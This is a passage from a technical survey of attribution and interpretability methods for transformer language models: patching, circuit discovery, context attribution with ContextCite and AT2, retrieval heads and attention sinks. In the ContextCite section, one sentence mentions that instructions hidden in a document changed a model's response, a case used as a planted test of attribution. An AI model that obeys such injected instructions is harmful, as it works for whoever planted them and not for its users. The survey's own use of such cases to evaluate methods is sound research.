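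|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |

The five-step correction removes most of the error for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but almost none of the error for facts. A single correction can also overshoot when the patch is large, as it did in Pythia.

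Such errors can change which heads appear to belong to a circuit. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Zhang and Wang conclude that accuracy for single components and accuracy for connections are different goals. A simpler reason to expect this result is that GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several things together, while these comparisons score it against the effect of changing one.

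### How much the scores vary

Even exact patching scores depend on the inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small for individual "Mary and John" sentences and found that a connection's effect varied widely from one sentence to the next. Gradient estimates added further noise. The researchers also drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections with 50 in common would score 50 / 150, or 0.33.

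Small changes to the data or the settings produced very different circuits, both in GPT-2 and in two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Variation between sentences makes a circuit from a single search weak evidence about any particular connection. This variation is not in itself an error, since a connection may matter in one sentence and not in another. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

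The score used to judge a circuit can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts. In some InterpBench models, altered circuits scored higher than the built-in one while reproducing less of the model's behaviour.

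Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the patched activations around a circuit, which give its components inputs they would not normally receive. When they restored some of the normal activations in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. Some disagreement would be expected anyway, because the faithfulness score compared whole probability distributions and the second measure compared only final answers. The second measure also relied on patching, so it isn't an independent account of the mechanism. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose between methods based on small differences in faithfulness.

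### Are built-in circuits too clean?

Models with built-in circuits are small, and each carries out only one algorithm. Their training also discourages redundancy. The second training goal requires that patching a component in the circuit change the output just as it would in the compiled model, so a backup head that kept the output the same would violate it. These models therefore probably lack backup heads, which are one of the main reasons patching misleads in GPT-2 small. A method that recovers their circuits may still fail on learned circuits.

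Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the small size but argue that a method that fails even here will not give faithful results in large language models. Plain attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench, where the training may have made gradients unusually small, but it came close to the best methods on the pretrained models. This counts against their argument, since a method can fail on a built-in circuit because of how researchers built it.

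Some evidence suggests that the trained models are more realistic than compiled ones. In one example, their weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the change in accuracy was also more like the change in ordinary models. Neither finding shows that the mechanisms are as tangled as learned ones.

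The built-in circuit is also certain only for the kind of patching used in training. Components outside it had no effect when the researchers replaced their outputs with values from other inputs or with averages, but some did when the researchers replaced their outputs with zeros. The third training goal allows this, because a component can add the same vector for every input without violating that goal. Information flow routes could give such a component a high score because it contributes to the sum, and the test would count that as a mistake.

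## Attributing a language model's answer to its context

Circuits describe a model's components, but people who use a language model to answer questions from documents mostly want to know which sentences an answer came from. Context attribution scores each sentence by how much the answer depended on it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from finding sentences that support the answer. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a wrong answer without supporting it.

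### Two measures based on removal

Suppose the context consists of three sentences:

- A: The bridge opened in 1931.
- B: Its fiftieth anniversary was in 1981.
- C: It has four lanes.

Suppose we give a model three sentences of context and ask when a bridge opened, and it answers "In 1931". Method X scores the sentences 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while method Y scores them 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. To compare the methods, we remove sentences and measure how probable the original answer remains. All numbers in this example are invented.

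| Sentences kept | Probability of "In 1931" | Sum of X's scores | Sum of Y's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The top-k drop is comprehensiveness with logarithms of probabilities. It measures how far the answer's log probability falls without the k highest-scoring sentences:

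```
top-k drop = log p(answer, full context) − log p(answer, without top k)

X removes A:  log 0.90 − log 0.30 = 1.10
Y removes C:  log 0.90 − log 0.88 = 0.02
```

The linear datamodeling score tests all the sentences' scores together. The experimenter removes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of those that remain, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. For the last four rows of the table, the correlation is 1 for X and −0.2 for Y.

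### ContextCite and averaged attention

The ContextCite method estimates scores from removals in three steps:

1. Delete a random set of sentences and compute the probability of the original answer.
2. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the answer from which sentences were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

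In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences mattered. The linear model assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which fails when one sentence can replace another. In the bridge example, removing A lowers the log odds by 3.0 and removing B by 0.8, but removing both lowers them by 6.1. Even so, the scores predicted the effects of random removals well on real texts.

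Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other scores on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. Their attention score averaged the weights over all heads and layers, then summed them for each sentence. It performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model.

Both measures favour methods based on removal, but ContextCite also passed a test in which researchers planted the cause. When instructions hidden in a document changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95 percent of the time.

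### One coefficient per head

Averaging might have failed because it counts every head equally. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini listed a player's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended strongly to those three numbers in the context, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

Their method, AT2, which did best of the existing methods in the hidden-passage test, learns how far to rely on each head:

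1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them. For each sentence of an answer, record how much attention each head gives to each token of the context.
2. For each prompt, remove 32 random sets of tokens, each containing about half of them, and compute the probability of the original answer each time.
3. Start with the same coefficient for every head, which is equivalent to averaging. Adjust the coefficients until the resulting scores predict the effects of the removals as well as possible.
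4. For a new answer, multiply each head's attention by its coefficient and add up the results. This step needs no removals.

```
score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(s)
```

Here A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to sentence s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is the learned coefficient. The two methods in the bridge example could be using the same three heads:

| | A | B | C | Learned coefficient |
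|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average (method Y) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | |
| Learned mix (method X) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of questions and summaries, using 400 examples from each. They also tested a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on two further datasets. For this model, the methods also scored the written reasoning. The table shows the top-5 drop, the linear datamodeling score and the computation needed for each new answer.

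| Score | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | About level with many ablations per answer | Less than half a forward run |
| Averaged attention | Consistently below AT2, and poor for Phi-3.5-mini | Similar to AT2 |
| Gradient norm | Consistently below AT2 | At least one backward run, over 8 times as long as AT2 |
| Ablation for each answer (ContextCite's method) | About level with AT2 | 32 to 256 forward runs |

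Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, so it uses less computation than running 32 ablations per answer only after about 2,000 answers. However, coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so one round of training can serve many tasks.

These results suggest that the attention weights of some heads indicate which parts of the context matter, and that averaging them with the weights of other heads obscures this information. The most useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across layers in the other two models. This may be why averaging over all layers worked so badly for the Phi models.

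The coefficients also add information that the attention weights lack. A head that usually writes nothing relevant can get a coefficient near zero, and a head that usually makes the words it attends to less likely can get a negative coefficient. But each coefficient is the same for every text, so it captures only the head's typical effect. AT2 therefore doesn't show that a raw heat map, even from a well-chosen head, is a good explanation.

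Like raw attention weights, AT2's scores don't depend on which word the model wrote. If "dog" was almost as probable as "cat", AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" even though the model wrote "cat". AT2 scores each token separately, so it can't show that two sentences matter only in combination.

### Training and testing on the same standard

AT2 learns from the effects of removals, and both measures test it on those same kinds of effects. The test examples were new, so AT2 could not succeed by memorising answers. But averaged attention and the gradient norm were not trained, so part of AT2's lead over them may come from having been trained on the kind of effect being tested. A fairer comparison would also learn a mix of gradients from different layers. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that trained attention beats an untrained gradient score, but it does not show that attention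 contains more information than gradients do.

The removals also work through attention, because the researchers removed a token by masking it so that no head in any layer could attend to it. A token that no head attends to would therefore have no effect in the test, and AT2 also gives it a score of zero. The test is less circular than this suggests, because masking a token everywhere is much like deleting it. Only heads move information between positions, so the main difference is that later tokens keep their original positions. ContextCite deleted the sentences outright, and averaged attention showed the same weakness there in an earlier Phi model.

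A more serious concern is that the coefficients might reflect how the model responds to the fragments that random removals leave. They still worked when the experimenters removed whole sentences, so this is less likely to explain the whole result.

One experiment instead tested whether AT2's scores could be used to improve the model's answers. In HotpotQA, each question requires two passages, and the prompt also contains several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than keeping those chosen by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per prompt. AT2 probably beat ablation because 32 ablations give noisy scores, while AT2 had learned from many prompts. The improvement shows that AT2 finds useful passages, but not that the model's original answer depended on them.

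### Heads that copy from the context

AT2's fixed coefficients would be a poor choice if the model relied on different heads each time. Research on retrieval heads, which find information in a long text and copy it into the answer, is relevant here. Researchers usually look for them with a hidden-passage test. A head counts as retrieving at a given step if its largest attention weight is on a token in the hidden passage and the model then writes that same token.

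Earlier work averaged over many texts to get one fixed list of retrieval heads per model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead recorded which heads were retrieving at each step. The table shows how much the set of heads at each step overlapped with the 20 heads that retrieved most often, and with the set at the previous step. Overlap is again the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set.

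| Model | Heads in the model | Retrieving at an average step | Retrieving at least once | Overlap with fixed 20 | Overlap with previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

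The active heads clearly change from one token to the next, but their overlap with the fixed list is low partly because the two sets differ in size. In Llama 3.1, even if all 13 active heads were among the fixed 20, the overlap would be only 13/20, or 0.65. An overlap of 0.35 means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 were on the list.

Lin and colleagues also report that the overlap falls to 0.12 with a fixed list of 100 heads. With 13 active heads, the overlap with a list of that length can't exceed 0.13, so the list must have included nearly all of them, contrary to the paper's conclusion that even a longer list misses most of the active heads. The model seems to draw on a fairly stable pool of about a hundred heads, using a few at a time.

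That would suit AT2. Its coefficients are fixed, but the attention weights they multiply change with every token. When a head in the pool is not retrieving, it may put little weight on the passage, and it then adds little to the score whatever its coefficient.

The researchers also masked the active heads at each step and had the model generate the token again. In Llama 3.1, this nearly eliminated correct answers. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list did much less damage, presumably because some of those heads were inactive at that step. For copying, attention at a particular step therefore identifies heads that the answer depends on. The method uses more than attention, though, because it counts a head only if the model writes the token that the head attends to.

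Details of the search affect which heads it finds. Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) found in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* that the original software put a start-of-text marker before the hidden passage. Without the marker, the number of heads in Llama-3.1-8B meeting the usual threshold for retrieval heads fell from four to two. Some heads may have been attending to the marker rather than the answer.

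The definition also requires literal copying. If a passage says that someone lives next to the Louvre and the question asks who has been to Paris, the model has to combine the passage with the fact that the Louvre is in Paris. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) instead scores heads by how they contribute to the output. When the outputs of the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B were replaced with averages, the model's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0 on questions that cannot be answered by copying. Replacing the outputs of the 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based search lowered the score only to 0.292. A score of 0 could also mean that the model had stopped producing sensible text, but the contrast suggests that searches for copying miss heads that matter for other uses of the context.

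### Results from other tests

*Citation Failure* (2025) compares methods for citing the passages that support a response, including QR, which selects attention heads suited to retrieval, and ICR, which combines all heads. It reports that AT2 and QR beat ICR for almost every model and task. This result, judged by a standard other than removal, supports the view that choosing heads works better than averaging them.

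On the paper's own benchmark, however, a search method that compares texts without using the model's internals mostly did better than the attention-based methods. Such a method has no information about what the model used, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a passage supports the answer. Attention-based citations also got worse when the context included the model's written reasoning. That could be a fault, or the answer may have depended on the reasoning, which depended on the passage.

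*Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains through conversations in which a model carries out a task over several turns, and scores methods by how well they recover the links between earlier and later parts. On one of its two sets of conversations, ContextCite beat the attention scores for two of four models, by 55.3 to 52.3 for Phi-4-mini and by 54.0 to 50.0 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1. ContextCite needed 64 forward passes for each attribution, while the attention scores needed one. Because the gap is only three or four points, attention may be the better choice when there are many links to check.

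### When the model already knows the answer

Removal is a less reliable standard when the context repeats something the model learned in training. If the model had already learned when the bridge opened, it might give "In 1931" a probability of 0.85 even without sentences A and B. Removing both would lower the log probability by only 0.06, and A would look almost as irrelevant as the sentence about lanes.

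Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other methods that do not rely on attention weights. They compared each method's ranking of passages before and after training a model on text containing some of the same knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings' agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to top-ranked passages. The researchers consider this a failure because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model knows the fact.

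That objection is reasonable if the scores are meant to show which passages support the answer. If they are meant to show which passages the answer depended on, they should change when the model learns the fact, because the model no longer needs the passage. Either way, a low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says, so someone who discards low-scoring passages may throw away the evidence needed to check the answer. The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score cannot reveal this problem, because both also rely on removal.

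Trinh and colleagues did not test AT2, but its formula suggests that it could overstate how much an answer depends on a passage. A head's coefficient is the same whether or not the model can answer without the passage, so the passage's score can fall only if the heads attend to it less. If they attend to it just as much when the model can answer without it, the score will be too high.

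## Why the ranking of methods changes between models and tasks

Attention rollout did worse than integrated gradients in one deletion test on BERT and better in another. Averaged attention traced answers to their context almost as well as ContextCite for one language model but poorly for a second. Some causes of such changes are in the model or the task, and others are in the scores and how experimenters compare them.

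### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head, so the spare weight must fall on some token. This was usually the end-of-sentence token in translation models, and is usually the first token in left-to-right language models, where that token's value vector is also very short.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) isolated this cause by training models of about 60 million parameters that differed only in the attention step. They counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

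| Attention step | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights free | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Softmax, plus an artificial position with a zero value vector | 0% | 3.72 |

Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, and attention sinks appeared only when the weights had to add up to 1. In the last model, 73 percent of heads used the artificial position as their sink instead.

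*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a marked position and zero everywhere else. If ordinary tokens kept some weight at the other positions, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and then they could not supply the average at the marked position. A one-layer softmax model must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start token whenever it should output zero. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position.

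Sinks are more common in some models than in others. On ordinary text, Gu and colleagues found them in 77 percent of heads in GPT2-XL and 99 percent in Llama 3 8B. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and found them in 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78 percent in Llama 3.1 405B. When they trained small models on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and common after training on long ones.

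Raw attention gives a sink a high score for contributing almost nothing. In rollout the error grows with depth. Suppose every position gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in every layer:

```
to the first token, per layer:    0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4
to all other tokens, per layer:   0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6
to all others after 12 layers:    0.6^12 = 0.002
```

The first token can attend only to itself, so in rollout, weight that reaches it stays there. *ASAP* (2026) likewise describes sinks in vision transformers as points where rollout accumulates weight. Leaving the first token out of the final ranking helps. Removing it before multiplying the attention matrices is riskier, because rescaling the other attention weights would raise their combined share in each layer from 0.1 to 0.5, as if the heads had contributed five times as much.

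Erasing a sink can have a large effect even though its content hardly matters. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with a start token always in first position, then removed that token. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7 percent to 0.05 percent. Leave-one-out and raw attention would both rank this token high, while norm-weighted attention would rank it low. Including or excluding the start token can therefore change whether raw or norm-weighted attention agrees better with erasure.

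Removing an attention sink can also change the attention map with little effect on the answer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing a sink in the image part of a vision-language model's input shifted its attention to the sink in the text, while the answers stayed nearly the same.

Some newer models have a gate that can scale down a head's output, which reduces the need for an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The paper's own models, with about a million parameters, did not reproduce this. An attention map without a sink may look more sensible but be no more faithful, because the gate can switch off a head even when all its attention weights fall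 on meaningful words.

### Mixing with depth

An attention weight in a late layer applies to a vector that already combines many tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) used gradient lengths to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30 percent of positions.

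Yet a linear transformation of the final vector identified the position's own token 93 percent of the time. Both results can hold because the texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be only 1.7 percent, and a token can leave a recognisable trace in a vector that mostly reflects other words. The exact shares depend on the measure, and gradient lengths ignore contributions that cancel.

Ferreira and colleagues' training experiment shows that top-layer attention can be only loosely tied to the rest of a model. In a stricter version, they forced one score to match the words people had marked and checked whether the other scores then matched them too. The table shows how closely the scores matched those words, from 0 to 100, averaged over 15 training runs.

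| Score forced to match | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 |

Forcing top-layer attention to match barely changed rollout and gradients, whereas forcing rollout to match changed every score and lowered the classifier's F1 score from 94.4 to 91.1. This drop suggests that the model had changed the information it used.

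Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not determine its weights when the text has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have coordinates. In BERT they have 64. A small case has three tokens with one-coordinate values of 0, 1 and 2:

```
weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4  →  0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1
weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1  →  0.8 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 1
```

They therefore proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. It gives both cases the same scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In BERT, it differed more from raw attention on longer texts, and the large weights on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

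The proof does not make the weights arbitrary, though. Effective attention hides a difference in how much the output depends on the third value. Zeroing that value lowers the output by 0.8 with the first set of weights and by 0.2 with the second.

### Equally accurate models with different attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied bounded Dyck grammars, which consist of correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the last unclosed bracket. One would expect a model to attend to that bracket.

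Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention. The brackets in a matched pair contribute opposite vectors, so "(" and ")" cancel and the effect of "[" remains. Models with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99 percent accuracy. Raw attention cannot identify the decisive bracket in such a model. Norm-weighted attention does not identify it either, because "(" and ")" each contribute a vector with a positive length and only their sum is zero.

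The researchers also let models learn their own attention from 40 random starting points. All the models reached at least 97 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. On one string of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the first layer could pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Most of the variation therefore came from letting the first layer pass on more than type and depth.

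The maps may differ because the models solved the task in different ways, so the differences don't show that any map is wrong. Most of the models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so not all of them had learned the general rule. A comparison based on one trained model may not hold for another, equally accurate one.

### Preferences built into the scores

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for preferences unrelated to the task. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed commas and full stops, and the third put a fixed set of punctuation marks in random order. No word or position predicted the label, and the models performed at chance.

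For each method, the researchers recorded where the highest-scoring token fell in each of 1,000 test texts, and combined the results of ten training runs. The table shows how far these positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum). Each cell gives the values for the three datasets in the order above.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.66 / 0.05 |
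| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.03 |

Of the six methods, the plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the sixth, it tied for third-lowest. ModernBERT showed less position preference on average than the other model in two datasets, but a stronger preference for particular tokens in all three. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method and did not reflect these differences.

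Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences at least partly to the methods, because the methods disagreed about the same model. This is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't prove it. The output of a model trained on random labels may actually respond more to the first position than to others, and methods can also disagree because they measure different kinds of dependence.

The researchers then trained the models to recognise statements about causes, and the models did so almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, and the researchers tested every order. BERT's highest-scoring words fell slightly more often in the last sentence, and most preferences were small. Built-in preferences probably matter most when a text offers little clear evidence, or when a rank correlation includes the order of unimportant words. The study did not test attention.

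### Copying, classifying and text length

When a model copies a word, one head can attend to it and write it directly into the output, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. The attention weight is then a good indicator of the word's effect on the output. A classifier usually combines evidence from many words over several layers, so no single attention matrix captures all of it. Attention can do better than gradients when evidence is repeated, because self-repair masks duplicate tokens in the gradients but leaves their attention weights visible.

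The table gives a rough comparison between tasks by averaging Basu and Chakraborty's deletion win rates over seven language models. The chance level is 50.

| Task | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 57 | 47 |
| Long film reviews | 69 | 65 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 73 | 59 |
| News topics | 56 | 49 |

Attention's lead was smallest on long reviews, possibly because the test keeps the top 20 percent of tokens. That is four tokens in a 20-token review, where one wrongly chosen full stop takes up a quarter of the explanation, and 100 in a 500-token review, where a few mistakes matter less. Basu and Chakraborty write that news topics favour gradients, but with deletion, attention was ahead in six of the seven models.

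The choice of model mattered more than the choice of task. On long reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 44 in GPT-2 to 95 in Qwen 2.5. Language also made a difference, since GPT-2's win rate was 61 on short English reviews and 16 on French ones.

### Target, unit and sample size

The choice of output measure can hide how much a model depends on a word. Suppose removing a word lowers the logit difference between two classes from 7 to 5. The probability of the first class falls only from 0.999 to 0.993, so the word looks unimportant when measured by probability. The raw attention weights are the same in both cases, so their apparent accuracy changes only because the erasure score they are compared with changes.

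When researchers score sentences instead of tokens, the order can depend on whether they add or average the token weights. A sentence of 40 tokens with weights of 0.005 each has a total of 0.20, and one of five tokens with weights of 0.03 each has a total of 0.15. Adding ranks the long sentence first, while averaging ranks the short one first. Averaging over heads can also hide useful heads.

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, note that methods also differ in how much they depend on settings and chance. LIME can give different results each time it runs because it masks words at random. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can assign no importance to the black pixels that show a fracture in an X-ray. Raw attention doesn't have LIME's randomness for a fixed model, but it can vary a lot between training runs, as it did in Kobayashi and colleagues' translation models.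 Even averaged over five runs, the alignment error rate for their attention weights is uncertain by about 4 points, and testing more sentences on the same model does not reduce that uncertainty.

### Expected performance by condition

The table applies these causes to attention-based scores. "Conjecture" marks expectations that follow from a mechanism but that no cited study tested directly.

| Condition | Likely to do well | Likely to do badly | Support |
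|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attention sink | Norm-weighted attention | Raw attention, rollout with the sink included | Gu and colleagues for the short value vectors; conjecture for the ranking |
| Gated attention | Scores that include the gate | Raw attention | Conjecture |
| Late layers, influence of each position | Rollout with a measured residual share | Rollout with equal shares | Herasimchyk and colleagues |
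| Model trained to have plausible top-layer attention | Rollout | Top-layer attention | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Contributions that cancel | None of the three basic scores | Raw and norm-weighted attention | Wen and colleagues for raw attention; conjecture for norms |
| Grammatical agreement | Value zeroing, norm-weighted attention | Raw attention | *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* |
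| Copying from the context | Heads chosen for retrieval | Average over all heads | Lin and colleagues for the heads; conjecture for the average |
| Answers from long documents | Learned mix of heads | Average over all heads, in some models | Cohen-Wang and colleagues |
| Short reviews | Averaged attention, slightly better than random | No attention score clearly | Basu and Chakraborty, with deletion |
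| Evidence repeated in the text | Raw and norm-weighted attention | No attention score clearly | Conjecture |
| Only one training run | Norm-weighted attention | Raw attention | Kobayashi and colleagues, for translation |
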